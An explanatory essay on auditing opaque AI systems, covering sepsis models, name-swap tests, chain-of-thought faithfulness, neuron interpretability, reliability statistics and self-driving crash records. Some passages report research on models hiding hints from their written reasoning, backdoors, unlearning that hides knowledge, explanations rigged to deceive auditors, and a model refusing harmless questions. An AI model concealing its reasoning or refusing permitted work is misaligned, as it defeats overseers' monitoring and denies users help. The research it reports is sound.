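Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all tuned it. It outperformed the original at all four, where the original's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

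| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of version 2 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The same score means different things at different hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60 per cent of its cases. Most alerts were still false, a problem that Parasuraman and Riley described for rare conditions.

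The results may also overstate how well the new version performs. The researchers identified suspected infections from doctors' orders for antibiotics and a culture, which an alert can prompt. They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't make reliable predictions for them. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases. The study didn't examine whether the model saves lives.

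Version 1 was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum that people could have read if Epic had published it. Version 2 builds its score from many decision trees and is much harder to follow. Version 2 performed better, but this may be because of the local tuning and Epic's other changes to its method. Either way, version 1's simplicity did not prevent a bad choice of target. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, four years after the Michigan audit.

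### Changing a name or rewording a question

Language models read free text, unlike sepsis models, which take a fixed list of measurements, so an auditor can easily test them with two versions of the same request. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, suggest a test of this kind for online treatment recommendations. The auditor writes two patient profiles that differ only in the name, one common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other among Americans of African descent, and compares the recommendations. The same test would work for a chatbot that gives medical advice or sorts job applications.

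Kusner and Loftus warn that such tests can underestimate discrimination, because a name is only a small part of ethnicity. In the health programme, for example, changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed her score, since the software did not use race, yet the scores were strongly biased.

An auditor who runs the test only once can also find bias where there is none. Suppose a language model recommends interviewing a particular applicant in 70 per cent of runs, whatever her name is. Two runs will then disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To separate bias from this inconsistency, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the recommendation rates.

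The effect of rewording a question depends on the model and the kind of question. On questions about values, *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that people gave the same answer to different wordings about 85 per cent of the time. One language model did so about 90 per cent of the time, and the other eight always did. Reversing the order of the options in a political survey question shifted people's answers by 4.4 percentage points. It shifted three models' answers by half a point or less, but shifted the answers of a model from the company Mistral by 10.6 points.

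A model can give stable answers that contradict each other. One of the models repeated its answers about 93 per cent of the time when asked the same question again, but gave contradictory responses to opposite statements about personality 21 per cent of the time.

Rewording seems to cause more trouble for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tasks covered general research and customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted every task five times, and again with deliberate technical faults and with instructions reworded to keep the same meaning. Most agents coped well with the faults, but many did worse with the reworded instructions.

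To measure consistency separately from competence, Rabanser and colleagues use

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time or never scores 1, and one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. They found that overall reliability, which combines consistency with robustness and well-judged confidence, had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had improved much more. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.

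The study covers only two sets of tasks, and companies have since released stronger models. It also shows how errors in a test can mislead auditors. Earlier researchers had found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the agents' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better. Some of the apparent overconfidence had come from marking right answers as wrong.

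### Occasional failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models current in November 2026 on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four close variants, and to pass a family, a model had to answer all four correctly on four tries each, or 16 times in a row. The same five models passed 85.8 per cent of families on average.

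That drop is smaller than chance alone would produce. If a model had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing each try, it would pass all 16 tries about 61 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in particular questions. Across all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

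A small gap between models on a single try can become large when they are scored on consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind on whole families. Part of that gap came from Claude refusing to answer some harmless questions, which counted as failures.

Users would find it hard to predict where a model will fail. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail the other three in the family. What people find difficult is not a good guide either. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and logic, while the models showed the opposite pattern, and 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image. A user who expects a model to struggle with the same questions she does would trust it too little on logic puzzles and too much on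 images.

A second model might not catch these mistakes either. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three. Qazi and colleagues' traffic-light warning, which relied on ratings from three models, would probably be less useful on a question like that.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. People working without calculators got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, which is less than the best models managed on a single try. Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people could answer all 16 correctly, so we don't know whether people are more consistent than the models.

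### How much opacity is to blame

The health software was biased because its developers chose to predict cost, and the sepsis model went wrong partly because its developers relied on billing codes. Readable models would have had both problems, so the claim that opacity causes bias is mostly wrong.

The claim about unpredictability is stronger, at least for language models. A scoring formula with fixed inputs can't react to a change of wording because the wording isn't one of its inputs. This advantage is smaller than it seems, since somebody has to turn a patient's story into those inputs, and two clerks may do it differently. But once the inputs are set, anyone can work out the formula's output, whereas nobody can work out in advance how a language model will respond to a new paragraph of text.

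Opacity does the most harm by delaying the discovery of faults. Hospitals had used Epic's model for about three years before the Michigan audit appeared. If doctors had been able to read the model, one might have noticed that it used antibiotics to predict sepsis before any hospital switched it on. But a doctor could also have noticed this from a published list of inputs and a definition of the target, which a developer can provide even for an opaque model. Secrecy therefore contributed at least as much to the delay as opacity did. For the skin-lesion network, a list of inputs would not have helped, because the only input is a photograph and the list would not have mentioned ink.

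These audits required data and access, but nobody had to interpret a model's weights. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, scores and target, and the patients' later health. They note that outsiders can often document a disparity but can only guess at its cause. The Michigan researchers could compare Epic's scores with their own hospital's records, and D'Amour and colleagues could retrain the networks from scratch. Someone with only a chat window can swap names and reword questions, but can't find out what the developer trained the model to do.

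### What an audit can miss

An audit can find problems only in the groups and conditions it covers. When D'Amour and colleagues compared copies of a network for diagnosing skin conditions, they had 2,619 images of one medium skin type but only 109 of one of the darker types, too few to judge how much the copies differed on it. An audit of one version of a system may also reveal little about the next. Each health system tuned Epic's second model to its own patients, so the four in the 2026 study were in effect using different models, and a fifth hospital would need its own check.

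Missing or biased records are harder to deal with. The 2026 sepsis study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics. If doctors missed a patient's sepsis, the study counted her as healthy, and if the model missed it too, its prediction counted as correct. The study also checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major ones beyond those explained by differences in sepsis rates. But if doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, the records will understate that group's sepsis rate, and a model that makes the same mistake will pass the audit.

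## Evidence from explanations and from inside the model

Auditors of the skin-lesion network had to suspect surgical ink before they could test for it. A good explanation of the network's outputs might have pointed them to the ink straight away. Developers can get explanations by calculating how much each input contributed, having a language model write out its reasoning, or examining the network's internal parts. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what actually produced the output. Users can rarely check whether an explanation is faithful, and a convincing one can lead them to accept a wrong answer, as the experiments on advice found.

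### Dividing the credit between inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for an output. Many use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularised their use in machine learning in 2017 with SHAP.

A hypothetical model scores an engine's risk of failure from two features, high temperature (A) and low oil pressure (B). Its score is 0 with neither feature, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 10 with both. To explain the 10, the method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

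| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B, then A | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

A therefore gets 6 points of credit and B gets 4. In general, the credit for feature i is the average, over all orders, of

v(S with i) − v(S)

where S is the set of features that come before i and v is the model's score with only those features. The credits always add up to the full score minus the score with no features. With 20 features there are more than a million possible sets, so software usually estimates the average from a sample or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

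A mechanic can't use the credits to predict how much a repair would lower the score. Repairing fault A, the temperature problem, would cut the score by 8, from 10 to 2, although A's credit is only 6. The credit is smaller because the two faults together add 4 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and the method splits those 4 points equally between them.

It is also unclear what it means for a model to have "only" some of its features, since the software has to replace a missing reading, such as oil pressure, with some number, and the choice of number can change the answer. If the engine monitor described earlier, whose two temperature readings, a and b, were always equal in training, learned the formula 2a, it outputs 20 when both readings are 10. If the software replaces a missing reading with 0, a gets all 20 points. If it uses the value that the other reading implies, each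 gets 10, although the formula ignores b. The first answer is better for finding out what the model uses, but to get it, the software has to run the model on readings of 10 and 0, which no engine in the data has.

### Explanations that ignore the model or hide its rule

Some attribution methods produce plausible explanations even after a network has lost what it learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change drastically. Some maps did, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps still outlined the object in the picture, much as a simple edge detector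 would.

An auditor who saw a neat outline of a lesion might conclude that the network had relied on the lesion, when the method would have drawn that outline regardless of the network's weights. The randomisation test takes little compute, so there is little reason to skip it. But passing it shows only that a method's maps depend on the weights, not that they are faithful.

A developer can also deliberately design a model to produce misleading explanations. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues did this with SHAP and a similar method called LIME. Both methods run the model on many altered copies of a case, which often don't resemble any real person. The researchers built a program that judged real defendants by race alone but used a harmless feature whenever it detected an altered copy. LIME's explanations mostly ranked the harmless feature as the most important. The trick worked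 less well on SHAP, but its explanations also often failed to rank race first.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a trick like this, so the trick matters mainly where the developer has a reason to cheat. An auditor could probably catch it by changing only the recorded race in real records, because the altered records would still look real.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The network produces these steps one word at a time, through the same opaque layers that produce the answer. Nothing forces it to include everything that affects the result, so the chain of thought is not a reliable log of the computation.

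Researchers test this by slipping in a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a clue that points to a particular option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is

(switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer).

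Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When training rewarded models for using hints, they used the hints more often but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

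Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of about 35,900 attempts. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. Across all models, the rate was 53.9 per cent when the hint was the user's opinion. Leaving out this kind of hint is worrying because chatbots readily agree with their users.

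The best of these results are much better than those from 2025, but part of the difference may come from the grading. Young reports that three ways of grading the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For example, a model may note the user's opinion and then "independently" arrive at it, and graders have to decide whether that counts as acknowledging the hint.

Young also searched for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

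The hint test may understate how useful written reasoning is, because a model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. To solve a hard enough problem, it has to write down intermediate steps, which a reader can check. Researchers at OpenAI have argued that written reasoning can help people catch bad behaviour even if it is incomplete.

This defence is getting weaker as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that people can learn less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

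Buyers have little basis for comparing models on chain-of-thought faithfulness. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report results systematically in its safety reports. One outside team has tested 18 leading models, so a common test is feasible.

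### Reading a network's parts

Researchers who distrust both kinds of explanation can examine the network itself. Its basic part is the neuron, or unit, which produces a number called its activation. In a language model, the network multiplies the activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

To find out what a neuron does, researchers collect the passages of text that activate it most strongly. They work out which words it makes more likely, then switch it off and see how the output changes. They can also trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its result. A circuit is a group of neurons that together carry out some step.

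For years this seemed hopeless for single neurons. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as responding to mixtures of unrelated inputs, such as one in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

Many researchers therefore trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. It converts a layer's activations, h, into a much longer list of features, f, and then tries to reconstruct h from them. If ĥ is the reconstruction, training minimises

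|h − ĥ|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most features to zero, so only a few are active at once and people can hope to name them. But researchers are then studying an approximation of the network, and they often can't tell from the usual summary scores whether a feature reflects anything the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with saliency maps.

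### The claim that neurons are readable after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its early evidence, some of which he had helped to find. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues counted a neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately. They estimate that about 90 per cent of these have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

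Cammarata argues that some neurons look muddled because their jobs grow by association. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains one neuron well, but it also shows how much the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as a single job. Cammarata accepts this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since.

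Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support part of the claim with work done in an Anthropic fellowship. They looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was active for questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that circuits traced through plain neurons have about as few parts as those traced through a sparse autoencoder's features.

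The most detailed evidence comes from Cammarata's own group. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is impressive, but it isn't enough to predict rare events. If a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand and the error rate is 5 per cent for both active and inactive passages, about 50 of every 51 predicted activations will be false.

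Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations in the part of the model they studied. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that researchers can concentrate on the few strong activations. In large models, though, even a small share can be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit on added error to 23 models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed for each token (a word or part of one) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A person who spent one minute on each of those 286,000 neurons would need more than two working years to read how the model produced a single token. AI agents can read faster, but someone would have to check their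 work.

### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

Other researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work.

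Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. Someone can know nearly every word in a foreign language and still be unable to follow a contract written in it. What a network does depends on how its neurons combine, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. Shone and Dunlap found, for instance, that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Those neurons were generally related to the fact, so a researcher could recognise them, but she would have to find them all to predict the effect of removing them. Cammarata lists the importance of combinations as an open question.

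### How much accuracy readable models give up

Another way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to build a model that people can read from the start. The classic argument for doing so comes from a project in the 1990s, in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a readable set of rules trained on the same records included a rule that asthma lowers the risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Using this rule to decide who could go home might have killed people. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, since it had presumably learned the same pattern and they could not see what else it had learned.

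In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model of the form

score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, asthma) + …

Each f is a curve or small chart that a doctor can inspect and, if necessary, correct. The model was about as accurate as the opaque models it was compared with. More recent comparisons on tabular data, described with Rudin's argument for readable models, also found such models only slightly less accurate.

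Images are harder because a single pixel, unlike a column headed "age", means nothing by itself. One approach is to make a network predict named concepts first, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then identify the species from those concepts alone. When Pang Wei Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020, their best version identified about 80 per cent of birds correctly, compared with about 82 per cent for an ordinary network. On knee X-rays, the approach lost no accuracy. A doctor could correct a mistaken concept and see the diagnosis change. But only the step from concepts to answer is readable, and how the network predicts that a wing is grey remains as opaque as before.

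No readable language model performs nearly as well as the leading ones. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small language models with nearly all their weights set to zero, which made it much easier to trace the circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. These models needed far more computing power than ordinary ones of similar ability. A hospital can reasonably demand a readable model for risk scores, or at least a comparison with one, but it has no such option for a system that summarises doctors' notes.

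### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Inspecting a model's internals has worked best for finding specific faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of models before and after further training, and used the differences to help an auditor find behaviours that the training had hidden. Some of these were backdoors, which stay inactive until a particular trigger appears in the input. An auditor who tested only the outputs would have to guess the trigger.

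They also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A safety team could easily miss this, because a model that hides the knowledge would do as badly on a test of it as a model that had forgotten it. Neurons were less useful for other tasks. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose, so a developer who only wants a filter would do better to train a classifier.

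A suspicious neuron or a highlighted patch of ink is a lead that testers still have to confirm. If removing the ink changed the skin-lesion network's diagnoses, the developer would have a good reason to delay deployment, even without understanding the rest of the network.

Ruling out faults would require a nearly complete account of the network, which nobody has. Even if researchers understood 98 per cent of a million neurons, 20,000 would remain unexplained, not counting combinations of neurons. The largest research teams now focus less on a complete account. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic towards catching and explaining bad behaviour in current models.

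A clean inspection can still be evidence that a model has no hidden fault, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often inspection finds faults that are there. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a certain kind of hidden fault, and the inspection never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the inspection finds 90 per cent of such faults, but only to about 7 per cent if it finds 30 per cent. Researchers can measure the detection rate on faults they have planted themselves, but faults that arise in ordinary training may be harder to find, and nobody knows how many of them inspectors have missed.

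## Test statistics and trials before deployment

A developer who cannot rule out faults by inspecting a network can still run it on many cases and count how often it fails. This method suits opaque systems because it requires no knowledge of the weights, and it produces evidence close to the kind that London accepts for drugs. But a test with no failures proves less than most people expect, especially where failures have to be very rare.

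### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and the cases are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high p could plausibly be after a clean run, testers look for the value at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

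p ≈ 3/n

After 300 cases without a failure, a tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. The 95 per cent describes the method, since a system that failed on 1 per cent of cases would pass 300 in a row about one time in 20. The 95 per cent is not the probability that this particular system is good enough, which also depends on how likely that was before the test. With one failure in n cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

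Before Auto-GCAS entered service on the F-16, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. But the pull-ups took place on only 103 flights, and a wrong map or a bad sensor could spoil every pull-up on a flight. If each flight counts as one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about one in 34.

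Testing for rare failures takes far more trials. The Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties. To show that a new system would do better, testers would need about 60,000 realistic encounters without a mistake.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some aircraft systems must fail less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand running in parallel.

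*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, looks for ways to avoid an impractical amount of testing and finds none. One idea is to extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, but this also takes too much testing. Another is to have separate teams each write a version of the program. If two versions each fail once in 32,000 hours, and either one can keep the aircraft flying, both should fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing one version would take 96,000 hours, which a hundred computers could complete in 40 days.

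This multiplication works only if the versions fail independently. Programmers may find the same parts of a problem hard and make the same mistakes there, and showing directly that joint failures are rare enough would require running both versions for 3 billion hours. Neural networks trained on similar data may be even more likely to fail together. For example, most of the models that Kelly and colleagues tested failed the same question.

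Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a clean run. If she began with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t clean hours behind it survives another s hours is

t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of getting through the next 1,000. An assessor could justify a much stronger claim only with very good reasons for confidence before the test began. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that they wrote their original paper because some safety-critical systems already had to meet a one-in-a-billion failure requirement.

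Aircraft makers get much of their prior confidence from strict control over how people write and review their code. Nobody writes a neural network's weights, so that source of confidence is weaker. A simpler backup system that has been checked can lower the reliability the network has to reach, provided the two don't fail together.

### The 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were at least as safe as those drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

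Safe cars would also often fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would have three fatal accidents on average over that distance, and would pass only 5 per cent of the time. A car twice as safe would pass about 22 per cent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 per cent. To show a modest improvement over human drivers in a test that allows some deaths, developers would need billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before release.

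RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that cars released early, rather than held back, might improve faster and so save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

### When the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that the test cases resemble real use, that the system stays the same, and that testers count failures correctly. In an exchange quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended the RAND calculation but said that it requires that neither the car nor the way people use it change.

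Suppose a system passes 3,000 test cases, which puts its failure rate below 0.1 per cent. In use, 2 per cent of cases are of a kind absent from the tests, and the system fails on one in ten of those. These failures alone produce an overall failure rate of 0.2 per cent, twice the supposed limit. Testing another 3,000 cases from the original source would not reveal the problem. Auditors found this kind of distribution shift when they took Epic's sepsis model from one hospital to another.

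A software update can also undermine a safety record as evidence. A fleet might drive billions of miles without a death and then get new software. If the update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that kills someone every million miles, the expected death rate from that possibility is one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate. The earlier miles can lower this figure only by showing that the company's previous updates were sound. Phil Koopman, who studies self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that a big software change can bring new problems and that this is "not hypothetical".

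Miscounting is easier to correct if testers know how bad it is. If they notice only half of all failures, a run of n trials with none recorded gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 6/n instead of 3/n. Miscounting can also exaggerate failures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22 per cent were serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police. Companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, while about half of the crashes people have go unreported. Comparing the raw counts would have made the self-driving cars look much worse than they were.

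### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has the largest published record of driving without a person at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million such miles in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
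|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. These counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

The benchmark comes from police records and mileage data for the same counties, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used similar methods earlier, on the first 56.7 million miles, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The injury benchmark includes an allowance for the estimated 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this allowance, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74 per cent fewer injury crashes.

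*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by IIHS, supports the direction of the result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and finds 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco the reduction was 35 per cent, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The two studies cover different periods and count different crashes, but the gap is wide enough to be a reason not to treat any single percentage as exact.

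Critics have raised several objections:

- **Deaths are still too few to judge.** Koopman told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that this will take a billion miles. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately. Its total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure assumes no deaths and an unchanged system, and Waymo pools many software releases.
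- **Conditions have been mostly good.** None of the five areas gets much snow, and Waymo suspended service in San Antonio after floodwater swept one of its cars away.
- **Many of the cars are empty.** Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries.
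- **Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody.** Streetsblog NYC reports that Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped to let children off.

None of these seems strong enough to overturn the finding on injuries within the areas and conditions covered. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, so it doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo agrees that comparing the cars with such drivers would be useful but notes that nobody knows how many miles they drive.

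For validation before deployment, the timing of Waymo's crash data matters more than the percentages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and according to IIHS its cars drove only 74,000 driverless miles there that year. Even with no deaths, that distance could show only that the fatality rate was less than about 3,700 times the human rate. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence when it launched, such as simulations and test drives with a person at the wheel. In one study, its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend partly on how realistic the simulation was. The crash record, which Waymo describes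 as "post-deployment validation", can confirm only after the launch that the decision was sound.

### An eye test without a doctor

Doctors can test an opaque AI system in a clinical trial, as they would a drug. Such trials are practical because the failure rates that matter are often a few per cent or more, so hundreds or thousands of patients are enough to measure them.

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and many patients don't see an eye specialist often enough to catch the damage early. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) tested software that diagnoses this damage from photographs taken in a doctor's surgery, without a specialist. The researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of diabetic eye disease. Staff at the surgeries took the photographs after standard training. Specialists at a separate reading centre judged the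 same eyes from more detailed images, and the researchers treated their diagnoses as correct.

The researchers fixed the pass marks in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results. The system had to detect more than 85 per cent of people with more than mild disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 per cent of the others. It detected 87.2 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent (88.3 to 92.7). It could give a result for 96.1 per cent of patients. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the system on this evidence, the first time it had authorised an autonomous diagnostic AI.

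The system missed about 25 of the 198 people with the disease. That failure rate would be unacceptable in an aircraft controller, but many of these patients would otherwise have had no eye examination. The lower end of the first interval is below the 85 per cent pass mark, so the true detection rate could be slightly under it. The trial measured agreement with specialists and did not show that fewer patients go blind.

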